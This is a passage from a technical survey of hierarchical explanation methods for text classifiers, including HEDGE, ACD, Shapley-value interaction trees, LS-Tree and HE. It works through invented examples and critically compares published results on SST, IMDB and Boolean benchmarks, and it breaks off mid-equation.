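Chen and colleagues introduce the method with the negative review "a waste of good performance". An invented classifier, used here for illustration, gives padding a 0.50 probability of being negative. "Waste" adds 0.30 and "good" subtracts 0.20. Some pairs have a further effect when both words are present: +0.25 for "waste" and "good", +0.10 for "waste" and "of", and −0.05 for "good" and "performance". The whole review therefore gets 0.90.

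The first step has four possible cuts and no neighbouring phrases, so each index is the probability for the whole text, minus the probabilities for the two parts, plus the probability for padding, which is 0.50.

| Cut | Left part | Right part | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / waste of good performance | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| a waste / of good performance | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| a waste of / good performance | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
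| a waste of good / performance | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

HEDGE makes the last cut. The later steps work the same way. The neighbouring phrases don't change any index because this classifier has only pair effects.

| Step | Cut | Index | Scores of the new phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a waste of good / performance | −0.05 | +0.90, 0 |
| 2 | a / waste of good | 0 | 0, +0.90 |
| 3 | waste of / good | 0.25 | +0.80, −0.40 |
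| 4 | waste / of | 0.10 | +0.60, 0 |

Positive scores support the prediction "negative". "Good" scores −0.40 alone, but adding it to "waste of" raises the score from 0.80 to 0.90. That is 0.50 higher than the sum of the separate scores, 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, so the tree shows that the classifier treats "waste" as reversing "good". The tree keeps "waste of good" together for two steps because any cut through the phrase would break the strongest interaction in the review.

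### Low is not the same as weak

In the example, HEDGE first separates "good" from "performance", which interact slightly, before splitting off "a", which interacts with nothing. The published formula keeps the sign of the interaction index, so the lowest value can be a strong negative interaction. HEDGE finds the weakest interaction only when none of the candidates is negative.

Negative interactions are common, since even two words of praise whose effects add up in logits interact negatively in probabilities. HEDGE works with probabilities, so it would separate two such words before it cut next to a word with no effect. It also separates words that duplicate each other, as in a logical OR, where either word is enough.

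The sign of the interaction also depends on the class. In the earlier "not good" example, the interaction was −3.0 for the positive logit. If the classifier predicts "negative", the reversal supports the prediction, and HEDGE keeps the two words together. If the classifier predicts "positive" for a review containing "not good", the reversal opposes the prediction, and HEDGE may separate "not" from "good" early. The tree is therefore better at preserving combinations that support the prediction than those that oppose it.

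### Why split instead of merge?

Chen and colleagues prefer splitting to merging because errors in the word scores accumulate as a merging algorithm builds larger phrases from them. Their evidence includes a negative SST review that an LSTM classified as positive. In HEDGE's tree, "bravura" is positive and "emptiness" is negative, but "bravura exercise" turns "in emptiness" positive, which explains the wrong prediction. ACD's tree gives both words the opposite sentiment and does not capture the interaction.

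This example is one selected review, and the two methods differ in how they score phrases as well as in whether they build the tree by merging or splitting. ACD used contextual decomposition, while HEDGE ran the classifier on each phrase alone. If contextual decomposition scores "bravura" wrongly, it would also do so in a tree built by splitting. A fair test of the argument would build both kinds of tree from the same scores, which ACD's algorithm allows.

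Splitting has a similar weakness because HEDGE never reverses a cut, so a phrase that straddles an early cut cannot appear anywhere in the tree. The first cuts also divide the longest phrases, where the index combines many separate interactions. In the invented example, the cut between "waste" and "of good performance" had an index of 0.35, which combined two pair effects. A positive and a negative interaction across the same cut could cancel, and HEDGE would then split both pairs.

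### Two negations

The paper's most useful example compares the trees for an LSTM and BERT on a positive SST review containing "not a bad". BERT classified the review correctly, but the LSTM classified it as negative. BERT's tree isolates "not a bad" at the first step as a phrase that supports the positive prediction. The LSTM's tree shows no such combination, and "bad" pushes the prediction towards negative. Chen and colleagues conclude that only BERT used the negation.

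That diagnosis is plausible, because the LSTM that Arras and colleagues trained on SST had the same problem.

The LSTM again misclassified an example containing the words "it never fails to engage us". Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) reproduce the HEDGE and ACD trees for this example in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*. HEDGE separates "it never" from "fails to engage us" early, while ACD starts by merging words such as "fails" and "to". They take HEDGE's tree as evidence that the LSTM did not capture the interaction between "never" and "fails", which they say ACD does not show.

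But HEDGE might cut early between "never" and "fails" either because the LSTM has learned part of the reversal or because the two words don't interact. Suppose the LSTM's probability of "negative" is 0.50 for padding, 0.60 for "never", 0.90 for "fails" and 0.70 for "never fails", so it has learned part of the reversal but still predicts "negative". The index for that class is 0.70 − 0.60 − 0.90 + 0.50 = −0.30, and HEDGE would cut there early. If the two words didn't interact, the index would be zero, and HEDGE might still cut there.

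The same problem affects the "not a bad" comparison, because each tree explains the class its model predicted. A reversal that raises the index in BERT's tree lowers it in the LSTM's. Running the LSTM on "bad" and "not a bad" separately would show whether it missed the negation, which it did if both outputs are equally negative. Explaining the positive class in both models would also make the trees easier to compare.

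### Removing the top-scored words

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on SST and on IMDB, which contains longer film reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. They used 2,000 randomly chosen IMDB reviews to limit computation. The LSTM's accuracy was 84.2% on SST and 87.0% on IMDB, compared with 85.0% and 90.1% for the CNN and 92.4% and 93.0% for BERT.

Their main measure was AOPC, the average fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top-scored words, here the top 20%. The table compares HEDGE with five of the other methods, and higher values are better. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. SampleShapley and KernelSHAP both approximate Shapley values.

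| Method | SST: LSTM | SST: CNN | SST: BERT | IMDB: LSTM | IMDB: CNN | IMDB: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| Occlusion | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |
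| Contextual decomposition | 0.384 | – | – | 0.495 | – | – |

HEDGE came first in every column and also on a second measure, which replaces the words with padding and compares log probabilities. Its leads on SST are small, between 0.007 and 0.015, and the results have no margins of error. When Chen and colleagues removed fewer words, occlusion sometimes did better than HEDGE. They suspect this is because occlusion picks single words in much the same way as the test removes them.

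HEDGE's advantage in computation is clearer. SampleShapley came close to HEDGE on SST but, according to Chen and colleagues, needed 200 times as much computation. That comparison covers the word scores, which take one run of the classifier per word, but not the computation needed to find where to split the sentence.

AOPC tests only how HEDGE scores single words, since the scores come from the bottom row of the tree. The result would be the same if HEDGE had cut the sentence at random. It's still surprisingly good for BERT, given how poorly scores for single words did in Jin and colleagues' comparison with a linear model.

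LIME's scores on BERT look wrong. LIME was competitive on the LSTM and the CNN, but on BERT it scored 0.134 for SST, less than a third of occlusion's score. Chen and colleagues conclude that LIME cannot fully explain a network as deep as BERT. In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (2023), Ju, Zhang and colleagues later ran many of the same methods on another BERT model for SST. They used 2,000 altered copies of each sentence for LIME, and their figures are also for the top 20% of words.

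| Method | Words deleted | Words replaced with padding |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.558 | 0.566 |
| HEDGE | 0.441 | 0.467 |
| Occlusion | 0.420 | 0.433 |
| ACD | 0.390 | 0.383 |

HEDGE and occlusion scored slightly lower than in the original experiment, but LIME scored four times as high as before and clearly ranked first. BERT's depth therefore can't explain the original result. A more likely explanation is that the two teams set up LIME differently, for example by using different numbers of altered copies. Ju and colleagues also used whole phrases from HEDGE's tree to choose which words to remove, so their figure for HEDGE doesn't test its word scores alone.

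On MNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, HEDGE scored 0.709 with deletion, against 0.789 for LIME and 0.682 for occlusion. In this second experiment, HEDGE again scored slightly higher than occlusion, but it did not repeat its lead over LIME on BERT.

AOPC values from different papers can differ widely even on similar data, so they are only useful for comparing methods within one experiment. Chen, Li and colleagues tested HEDGE with BERT on Rotten Tomatoes snippets, the source of SST's sentences, and got an AOPC of only 0.134 when they deleted the top 20% of words.

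### Scattering a phrase

To test phrases, Chen and colleagues introduced the cohesion score. It takes the highest-scored phrase in a tree, removes its words from the sentence and puts them back one at a time at random positions. For example, scattering "waste of good" might produce "good a of performance waste". If the classifier relied on the words as a phrase, its probability for the predicted class should fall. The score averages the fall over $Q = 100$ shuffled versions of each of the $N$ sentences:

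$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\Big[p(\hat{y} \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y} \mid \bar{x}_i^{(q)})\Big],$$

where $x_i$ is the original sentence and $\bar{x}_i^{(q)}$ is a shuffled version.

| Method and model | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| HEDGE, CNN | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |

HEDGE beat ACD on the LSTM by only half a percentage point of probability on SST and 1.2 points on IMDB. Phrase length could explain part of that gap, because scattering a longer phrase disturbs more of the sentence. Both methods can select very long phrases, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length.

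The difference between the models is much larger. Scattering a phrase reduced BERT's probability by 12.4 points on SST and the LSTM's by 2.0. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that BERT makes more use of context, which fits the "not a bad" example. But scrambling any part of the text might also lower BERT's probability. Scattering an unimportant phrase of the same length would show how much of the drop depends on HEDGE's choice of phrase.

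### Guessing the model's prediction

Chen and colleagues picked 100 IMDB reviews at random and showed them with explanations to nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers used each explanation to guess whether the LSTM had predicted "positive" or "negative", or answered "N/A" if they couldn't tell. Each explanation was the top-scored word or phrase, limited to five words because HEDGE and ACD sometimes choose very long phrases. Chen and colleagues then counted how often the guesses matched the model's predictions.

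| Method | Share of matching guesses |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Occlusion | 0.82 |
| SampleShapley | 0.78 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

With 100 reviews, the four-point gap between HEDGE and LIME could easily be chance. The 21-point gap between HEDGE and ACD is too large to be chance, but it reflects only each method's choice of one short phrase, because the workers didn't see a tree. The students in Singh and colleagues' study did see trees, so ACD's good result there doesn't contradict its bad result here.

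The workers also had the review, so someone who ignored the explanation and correctly judged the review's sentiment would have matched the LSTM about 87% of the time, which was the LSTM's accuracy. HEDGE's phrases, in at most five words, did about as well, and ACD's did much worse.

HEDGE's result was lower for more accurate models. The guesses matched 89% of predictions for the LSTM (87% accurate in this test), 84% for the CNN (90% accurate) and 75% for BERT (97% accurate). Chen and colleagues see a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but the scoring rule may explain at least as much of the drop. HEDGE picks its top phrase by running the classifier on each phrase alone. In Jin and colleagues' tests, this worked about as well as sampling on an LSTM but much worse on BERT. A different scoring rule might therefore make BERT's predictions easier to guess without changing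 BERT.

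## Interaction trees built from Shapley values

HEDGE uses a signed interaction index to choose where to split the text, so it may separate two words because they have a strong negative interaction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, rank interactions by absolute value. They build the tree up from single words, merging two neighbours at each step. *Interpreting Hierarchical Linguistic Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier version of this work.

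The method needs only the classifier's outputs and replaces each missing word with a padding vector. It uses the logit of the true class, which avoids the false interactions that arise when probabilities flatten out near 1. If the classifier misclassifies the text, the tree explains the correct class rather than the predicted one.

### The interaction benefit

To measure how much the words of a phrase $S$ do together, Zhang and colleagues first treat the phrase as a single player, written $[S]$, and calculate its Shapley value in a game with the other words of the sentence. They then calculate a Shapley value for each word of the phrase in a separate game that leaves out the rest of the phrase. The interaction benefit is the difference:

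$$B(S) = \phi_{[S]}\big((N \setminus S) \cup \{[S]\}\big) - \sum_{a \in S} \phi_a\big((N \setminus S) \cup \{a\}\big),$$

where the large brackets hold the players in each game.

The words must be scored in separate games because their ordinary Shapley values already add up to the phrase's value, so subtracting them would always leave zero. In "not good", for example, the ordinary values are −2.0 and +0.5, which add up to the phrase's −1.5. In separate games, "not" gets −0.5 and "good" gets 2.0, so the interaction is −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2.0 = −3.0. For two words, the benefit always equals the Shapley interaction index. For a longer phrase, it is the sum of the interactions of every pair and larger group of words inside the phrase.

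Adding "very" to the invented classifier shows how the benefit works in a tree:

| Words present | Logit for "positive" |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "very" | 0.3 |
| "good" | 2.0 |
| "not very" | −0.2 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |
| "very good" | 3.0 |
| "not very good" | −1.5 |

For a whole sentence there are no other players, so the benefit is the full output minus the output for each word alone. Here it is −1.5 − (−0.5 + 0.3 + 2.0) = −3.3. This number combines all the interactions in the sentence, and the tree divides it among the joins. The share of a join between two parts, $S_1$ and $S_2$, is

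$$B_{\text{between}}(S_1, S_2) = B(S_1 \cup S_2) - B(S_1) - B(S_2).$$

A single word has a benefit of zero. Applying the formula from the top of the tree to the bottom therefore gives

$$B(N) = \sum_{\text{joins}} B_{\text{between}}(\text{left part}, \text{right part}).$$

"Very good" has a benefit of 0.7 without "not" and −0.3 with it, which averages to 0.2. In a tree that joins "very good" first, the upper join gets −3.3 − 0.2 = −3.5. In a tree that joins "not very" first, the lower join gets −0.5 and the upper one −2.8. The joins in each tree add up to −3.3, as they would in any tree, so the sum is no evidence that a tree has the right groups.

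A join's score also includes changes inside its parts. Of the −3.5 in the first tree, −4.0 comes from combinations of "not" with one or both of the other words. The remaining +0.5 is the difference between the benefit of "very good" without "not" (0.7) and its average benefit (0.2). Zhang and colleagues report the two components separately, which shows how much of a join's score comes from combining words across its two parts.

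### Which neighbours merge

Merging the pair with the largest benefit would be the obvious rule. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the benefit by a total that includes the pair's other effects. For neighbouring parts $a$ and $b$, with $a'$ to the left of $a$ and $b'$ to the right of $b$, the density ratio is

$$r(a,b) = \frac{|B_{ab}|}{|B_{ab}| + |B_{a'a}| + |B_{bb'}| + |\phi_a| + |\phi_b|}.$$

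$B_{ab}$ is the benefit between $a$ and $b$, and $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are the Shapley values of $a$ and $b$, each computed with the other removed. The algorithm merges the neighbouring pair with the highest ratio, recalculates the ratios and repeats until one group is left.

| Pair in "not very good" | Benefit | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "very" | −0.5 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.65) = 0.15 |
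| "very" and "good" | +0.2 | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.13 |

The algorithm would merge "not very" first. "Not" and "good" have a much larger benefit of −3.5, but they aren't neighbours.

Because the ratio is relative, it can be high for words that hardly affect the prediction. Suppose two function words have a benefit of 0.02 and every other term in the denominator is 0.01. Their ratio is 0.02 / 0.06 = 0.33, more than twice that of "not very". Some published trees begin with uninformative pairs. The CNN's tree for "A deep and meaningful film" first merges "a" with "deep". The tree for ELMo, a network that builds word vectors with LSTMs, first merges "it" with "could" in "But it could have been worse". Many first merges are more informative, such as "no pleasure", "falls flat" and "like idiots".

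Computing exact Shapley values takes too many model runs for most sentences, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them by drawing random orders in which to add the words. To find out how many orders they needed, they estimated each sentence's word values twice and compared the results. The values became stable at about 1,000 orders, except for BERT, which needed more. They attribute this to more complex interactions inside BERT.

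They also compared estimated benefits with exact ones and found small errors above 1,000 draws, but only on sentences of up to ten words. Sampling is unnecessary at that length, because a ten-word sentence has only 1,024 combinations of words and the classifier can be run on all of them. The accuracy on longer sentences remains unchecked. Adding the words of a 19-word sentence one at a time takes 19 runs of the classifier, so 1,000 orders take about 19,000 runs for the single words alone. HEDGE needs at most about 2,700 runs for a whole tree.

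### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true interactions inside BERT, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on 2,048 Boolean functions. Each function combines 11 binary variables in two levels of AND and OR. In half of the functions, AND joins neighbouring variables into groups and OR joins the groups, as in (a AND b) OR (c AND d). In the other half, OR forms the groups and AND joins them. A good tree should contain these groups.

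Precision is the share of the tree's groups that are in the function, recall is the share of the function's groups that are in the tree, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The comparison included HEDGE and trees built by merging the neighbours with the highest signed or absolute Shapley interaction index.

| Method | F1, AND groups | F1, OR groups | Average F1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
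| Density ratio | 45.02 | 45.62 | 45.32 | 97.77 |
| Signed index, merging | 46.02 | 0.00 | 23.01 | 49.90 |
| HEDGE | 46.02 | 0.00 | 23.01 | 49.90 |
| Absolute index, merging | 29.77 | 29.74 | 29.76 | 61.25 |
| Random tree | – | – | 13.18 | 27.78 |
| Left- or right-branching tree | – | – | 8.35 | 18.07 |

An F1 of 46 is the highest possible average. A binary tree over 11 variables has nine groups larger than one variable and smaller than the whole set, while no function has more than five groups to find. If a function has three groups, a perfect tree has a precision of 3/9, which gives an F1 of 50. The extra groups are unavoidable because a binary tree must join two members of "a OR b OR c" before it can add the third. There are 1,024 ways to cut a row of 11 variables into groups of neighbours, the same as the number of functions in each half. The best possible F1 averaged over all of them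 is 46.02, which is what HEDGE and the signed index scored on AND groups.

Their score of zero on OR groups comes from the sign. For two variables, the interactions are

$$\text{AND}(a,b):\; 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1, \qquad \text{OR}(a,b):\; 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1.$$

Either variable is enough to make an OR true, so the second adds nothing. In (a OR b) AND (c OR d), the index is −2/3 for $a$ and $b$ but +1/3 for $b$ and $c$. A method that merges the pair with the highest signed index joins $b$ with $c$, which rules out both correct groups. HEDGE splits instead of merging, but it also breaks up a correct group first, because cutting off $a$ or $d$ alone has an index of 0, while the cut between the two groups has an index of 1.

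On the Boolean functions, the signed index scored the same whether the tree was built by splitting or merging. In an appendix to *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, however, Chen and colleagues report that merging with their interaction score did worse than splitting. In their example, "a waste of good performance", merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree.

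Taking absolute values isn't enough either. Consider $a$ OR ($b$ AND $c$ AND $d$), where the correct group is $b$, $c$ and $d$:

| Pair | Interaction index | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | −1/3 | 0.18 |
| $b$ and $c$ | +1/6 | 0.25 |
| $c$ and $d$ | +1/6 | 0.50 |

The largest absolute interaction is between $a$ and $b$, so merging by this value first joins them across the group boundary. But $a$ also has a large effect on its own, which lowers the pair's density ratio. Merging by density ratio joins $c$ and $d$ first and then adds $b$. Dividing by the other effects therefore has an advantage, despite the problem with function words.

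This is the best evidence for the merging rule, but it tests only the rule, not the effect of padding on a model. A variable set to 0 is an ordinary input to a Boolean function, whereas a row of padding may make BERT behave erratically. Jumelet and Zuidema came closer to normal use by training networks to perfect accuracy on a formal language, so that they knew which grammatical rules the networks had to follow. Some interaction methods recovered these grammatical rules, but only in specific configurations.

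### Can the tree ignore distant pairs?

The method merges only neighbours, which assumes that words further apart interact less. To check this on SST, Zhang and colleagues calculated a similar density ratio for non-neighbouring pairs. They counted a merge as an error if any of those pairs had a higher ratio than the pair the algorithm chose.

| Merge | BERT | ELMo | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
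| First | 0% | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Second | 0% | 6% | 2% | 13% |
| Third | 0% | 12% | 2% | 19% |
| Fourth | 3% | 15% | 7% | 15% |
| Fifth | 3% | 16% | 7% | 14% |

The assumption holds well for BERT and the CNN but less well for ELMo and the LSTM, where about one merge in seven is wrong by the fifth step. BERT's low error rate is surprising because self-attention directly connects every pair of positions.

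These rates probably understate the problem. The ratio for distant pairs has up to four neighbouring interactions in its denominator, compared with two for adjacent pairs, so a distant pair needs a stronger interaction to reach the same ratio. In "not very good", the ratio for "not" and "good" is still 0.50, compared with 0.15 for "not very", so this example would count as an error. The check also stops after five merges, before most long-distance combinations would come up in a 19-word sentence. Ju and colleagues argue that considering only adjacent words can lose important long-distance interactions.

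The 2020 version also gives error rates on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), where a classifier decides whether a sentence is acceptable English. BERT's rates on CoLA are between 1% and 4%. For the other three networks, all 15 figures are identical to those for SST, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

### "Inconsistent emotional"

One of the trees explains a review that the network correctly classified as negative. "Emotional" counts as positive on its own, but the tree merges it with "inconsistent" into a phrase that counts as negative. The phrase stays negative when "a wildly" joins it at a later step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interaction with "inconsistent" turned "emotional" negative and led the network to the correct answer. They estimated these contributions from 2,000 draws.

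The change of sign alone wouldn't justify that conclusion because "inconsistent" might outweigh "emotional" without any interaction, as in ACD's example about the ensemble cast. The interaction benefit distinguishes the two cases, so it is more useful here than the phrase's colour or sign.

Zhang and colleagues used the cohesion score to measure whether the selected phrases matter to the prediction. Their method beat HEDGE on this score for all five networks they tested.

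### Comparing the trees with grammar

In "a wildly inconsistent emotional", "wildly" modifies "inconsistent", but the tree attaches it to "a". Zhang and colleagues measured how common such differences are by comparing their trees with those from the Berkeley Neural Parser. They again used F1, computed from the groups of words that the two trees share. A right-branching tree joins the last two words and then adds the preceding words one by one, regardless of the sentence or network.

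| Source of the tree | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.06 | 17.67 |
| ELMo | 15.38 | 16.72 |
| CNN | 15.19 | 11.69 |
| LSTM | 12.65 | 29.06 |
| Transformer | 3.45 | 23.49 |
| Random | 15.12 | 16.32 |
| Left-branching | 2.68 | 12.27 |
| Right-branching | 60.46 | 47.35 |

On SST, BERT's trees match the grammar only slightly better than random trees do. On CoLA, they match it more than twice as well as random trees, which makes sense for a task about grammar. But right-branching trees do far better on both datasets, because English phrases often begin with a short word such as "the" or "of" and continue to the right. So even BERT's score of 36.06 is weak evidence that the model groups words by grammar.

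Zhang and colleagues conclude that the logic of the networks' interactions differs greatly from human knowledge. That may be true of sentiment classifiers, which can often classify a text from a few strong words. But the score depends on the merging rule as well as the network. Merging two function words early because their density ratio is high can split a grammatical phrase, and later merges can't undo the split. A network may also represent grammar internally without using it in a way that produces large interactions in a single output.

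The trees for CoLA show some regularities. BERT's trees usually combined noun phrases first and added the subject almost last. The plain transformer tended to merge neighbouring parts in sequence, which would explain why it scores so close to a left-branching tree. The descriptions of the other networks are less reliable because the two versions of the paper contradict each other. In the 2020 version, Zhang and colleagues report that ELMo and the LSTM tended to build a subject, verb phrase and object structure, while the CNN picked out small groups with a preposition or article. In the 2021 version, they report the reverse.

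Later work that didn't build trees found a weak link between word interactions and grammar. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) measured interactions between pairs of words in Wikipedia text, using GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and a BERT model, which fills in masked words. In both models, interactions weakened as words got farther apart in the text, so the researchers compared only pairs the same number of positions apart. In GPT-2, words closer together in the grammatical structure consistently interacted more, but the rank correlations between grammatical distance and interaction strength were only −0.05 to −0.09. In BERT, the correlations were positive in some comparisons and negative in others.

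Idioms gave clearer results. In both models, words in the same fixed expression interacted more than other pairs. The effect was stronger for expressions like "close call", where the words lose their usual meanings, than for expressions like "near miss", where they keep them. This suggests that interactions depend on meaning as well as grammar, since a parse tree doesn't show how idiomatic a phrase is.

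### LS-Tree: measuring interactions on a parse tree

An explanation can also start from grammar instead of trying to rediscover it. Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, take the tree from a parser and measure how far the classifier departs from simple addition at each of its nodes. They run the classifier on the words of each node with padding in place of all the others. They then find the word weights $\psi_i$ that come closest to reproducing the results:

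$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{S \in \text{tree}} \Big[v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i\Big]^2.$$

Here $v(S)$ is the log probability of a chosen class for the words in $S$, minus the log probability of that class for padding alone. A 19-word sentence with a binary tree takes 38 runs, including one for padding, far fewer than HEDGE or the density ratio.

With the logits for "not good" as $v$, the tree's three nodes have values of −0.5 for "not", 2.0 for "good" and −1.5 for the whole phrase. The best weights are −1.5 for "not" and +1.0 for "good", which add up to −0.5 rather than the phrase's −1.5. No weights could reproduce all three values.

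Chen and Jordan justify the weights through the Banzhaf value, a variant of the Shapley value that treats every combination of the other words equally. They state that fitting weights to all possible groups of words gives the Banzhaf value, and that their method extends it to the groups in a parse tree. Fitting to all groups gives the Banzhaf value only if the fit includes a constant term, which their formula omits. In a two-word example, the tree contains every possible group, but the Banzhaf values are −2.0 and +0.5 while the fitted weights are −1.5 and +1.0. The weights still summarise the tree, but the Banzhaf value's properties don't carry over to them.

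To score the interaction at a node, Chen and Jordan first fit the weights without that node or anything above it. They then add the node back and measure how much the weights change. In "not good", the weights of the two words change from −0.5 and 2.0 to −1.5 and 1.0. The signed score is the sum of the changes, −2.0, and the absolute score is the distance between the two sets of weights, 1.41. If the classifier only added up a score for each word, neither weight would change.

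LS-Tree's fixed tree makes it easy to compare networks, because it scores the same phrases for each one. With HEDGE, the trees for BERT and an LSTM can contain different groups, as in the "not a bad" example. But LS-Tree cannot find an interaction in a phrase that the parser doesn't produce. If the parser attaches "wildly" to "inconsistent", the phrase "inconsistent emotional" never gets a score.

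### How far networks depart from addition

Chen and Jordan compared a linear word-counting model with a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on three sets of reviews. They correlated each network's LS-Tree weights with the word weights of the linear model:

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.591 | 0.580 | 0.465 |
| IMDB | 0.442 | 0.552 | 0.321 |
| Yelp | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.476 |

BERT had the lowest correlation on every dataset, and Chen and Jordan conclude that it is the least linear of the four models. But the correlation is an indirect measure of linearity, because a purely additive model with different word weights would also have a low correlation. It can also miss interactions. For the review "Funny but perilously slight", BERT's correlation was 0.938, yet its strongest signed interaction was at the node that joins "funny" to the rest.

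The position of the strongest interactions in the tree is better evidence. BERT's top-ranked nodes were on average further from the bottom than those of the other networks, so its strongest interactions more often involved whole clauses. Some of the difference may still come from the scale, because log probabilities flatten near certainty just as probabilities do. A network that gives very confident answers could therefore appear less additive than it is.

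Chen and Jordan also looked at words that reverse or contrast, such as "not" and "but". They compared the score of the word alone, and of the node directly above it, with the average score of all nodes for the same network. On SST, the ratios were as follows:

| Node | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" alone | 4.59 | 2.58 | 4.38 |
| Node above "not" | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| "but" alone | 1.44 | 0.45 | 1.76 |
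| Node above "but" | 1.69 | 1.50 | 2.15 |

All three networks have above-average interactions where "not" and "but" join their neighbours, while the linear model has none. The networks also give "not" a strong score by itself. Chen and Jordan suggest that they treat the word as evidence because it is more common in one class of reviews. The size of this score is hard to compare with that of the interactions, because a single word's score is its value of $v$, while a phrase's score is a change in fitted weights.

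On Yelp, which has far more training data, the ratio above "not" was 2.29 for the CNN and 1.38 for BERT. Chen and Jordan take this as a sign that the older networks had caught up with BERT. But BERT's average node score was more than four times the CNN's. Multiplying each model's ratio by its average score gives 1.03 for BERT and 0.37 for the CNN, so BERT's interactions with "not" were still larger in absolute terms.

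The word "while" allows a finer test because it can mean either "during" or "whereas". In a Yelp review where it meant "whereas", BERT's score above "while" was 2.17 times its average. In two reviews where the word referred to time, the ratios were 0.06 and 0.08. Chen and Jordan report the same pattern for the CNN and the LSTM, but the LSTM's ratio was 1.76 in one of the reviews where "while" referred to time. The BERT result is only an illustration, since three reviews are too few to show how the model handles "while" in general.

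Chen and Jordan's last experiment used interaction scores to detect overfitting, where a network learns accidental features of its training data. As the networks began to overfit, the scores varied more on test sentences than on training sentences. They compared 300 sentences from each set using a permutation test, which checks whether randomly dividing the sentences would often produce an equally large difference. The p-value fell below 0.05 when overfitting set in, so they propose using this drop as a signal to stop training. The test doesn't require labels, which would leave more labelled data for training. However, the new sentences must resemble the training data, because a change of topic or style could also alter the spread of the scores.

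## Grouping words that are not next to each other

In the invented classifier for "not very good", the strongest interaction is between "not" and "good". ACD, HEDGE and the density-ratio method can't group those two words without "very", because they follow the adjacency rule. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this restriction the connecting rule and argues that it can hide how a transformer reached its prediction. The paper's method, HE, merges the two groups that interact most strongly, wherever they are in the text.

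### Why distance might not matter to the classifier

One argument for grouping distant words comes from the design of transformers. Self-attention connects every pair of positions in every layer, so BERT can combine the first and last words of a text as directly as two adjacent words. This makes distant interactions possible, but a trained network may still have few of them. Singhvi and colleagues found that interactions in BERT and GPT-2 weaken with distance. Zhang and colleagues checked BERT on SST and found hardly any distant pairs that should have been merged first, although the ratio they used put distant pairs at a disadvantage.

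The other, more convincing argument comes from the task. In one MNLI example, the first sentence describes a buffet as available and the second mentions a place that "has a" buffet. BERT correctly predicts that the second follows from the first, and the key match is between "available" and "has a". Under the adjacency rule, a group can contain both only if it also contains everything between them. This problem can occur even in a short film review, such as "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", where six words separate "courage" from "is inspiring".

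Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, provide evidence about links between words that are not next to each other, without relying on any explanation method. Three annotators examined each of 7,071 items in which a classifier has to compare two texts for inference or fact checking. They marked pairs of phrases, one from each text, that justify the correct label. For example, the pairs for "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking" include "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking".

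Ray Choudhury and colleagues then removed the marked pairs from the inputs of six BERT-type classifiers. They focused on the type of pair that should matter most for each label, such as opposites for a contradiction. Removing pairs of short phrases of this type lowered the predicted class's probability more, per word removed, than removing random pairs did. With one exception, it also lowered the probability more than removing one marked phrase and one random phrase. For longer phrases in fact checking, removing random pairs mostly had the larger effect. The experiment suggests that BERT uses both phrases in a pair. It doesn't establish that the two phrases interact, which would also require removing each one separately.

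### How HE chooses a pair

HE can use any method that scores a group of words. Writing $A(g_i)$ for the score of group $g_i$ and $A^{-g_j}(g_i)$ for its score after removing group $g_j$, the interaction score is

$$\phi_{ij} = \big|A(g_i) - A^{-g_j}(g_i)\big| + \big|A(g_j) - A^{-g_i}(g_j)\big|.$$

Two groups interact strongly if removing either one greatly changes the other's score. HE starts with each word in its own group, merges the two groups with the highest $\phi_{ij}$, and repeats until all $n$ words are in one group, which takes $n - 1$ merges.

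With occlusion as the scoring method, this reduces to the usual four-term interaction. Let $v$ be the classifier's output and $N$ the full set of words. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
A(g_i) &= v(N) - v(N \setminus g_i), \\
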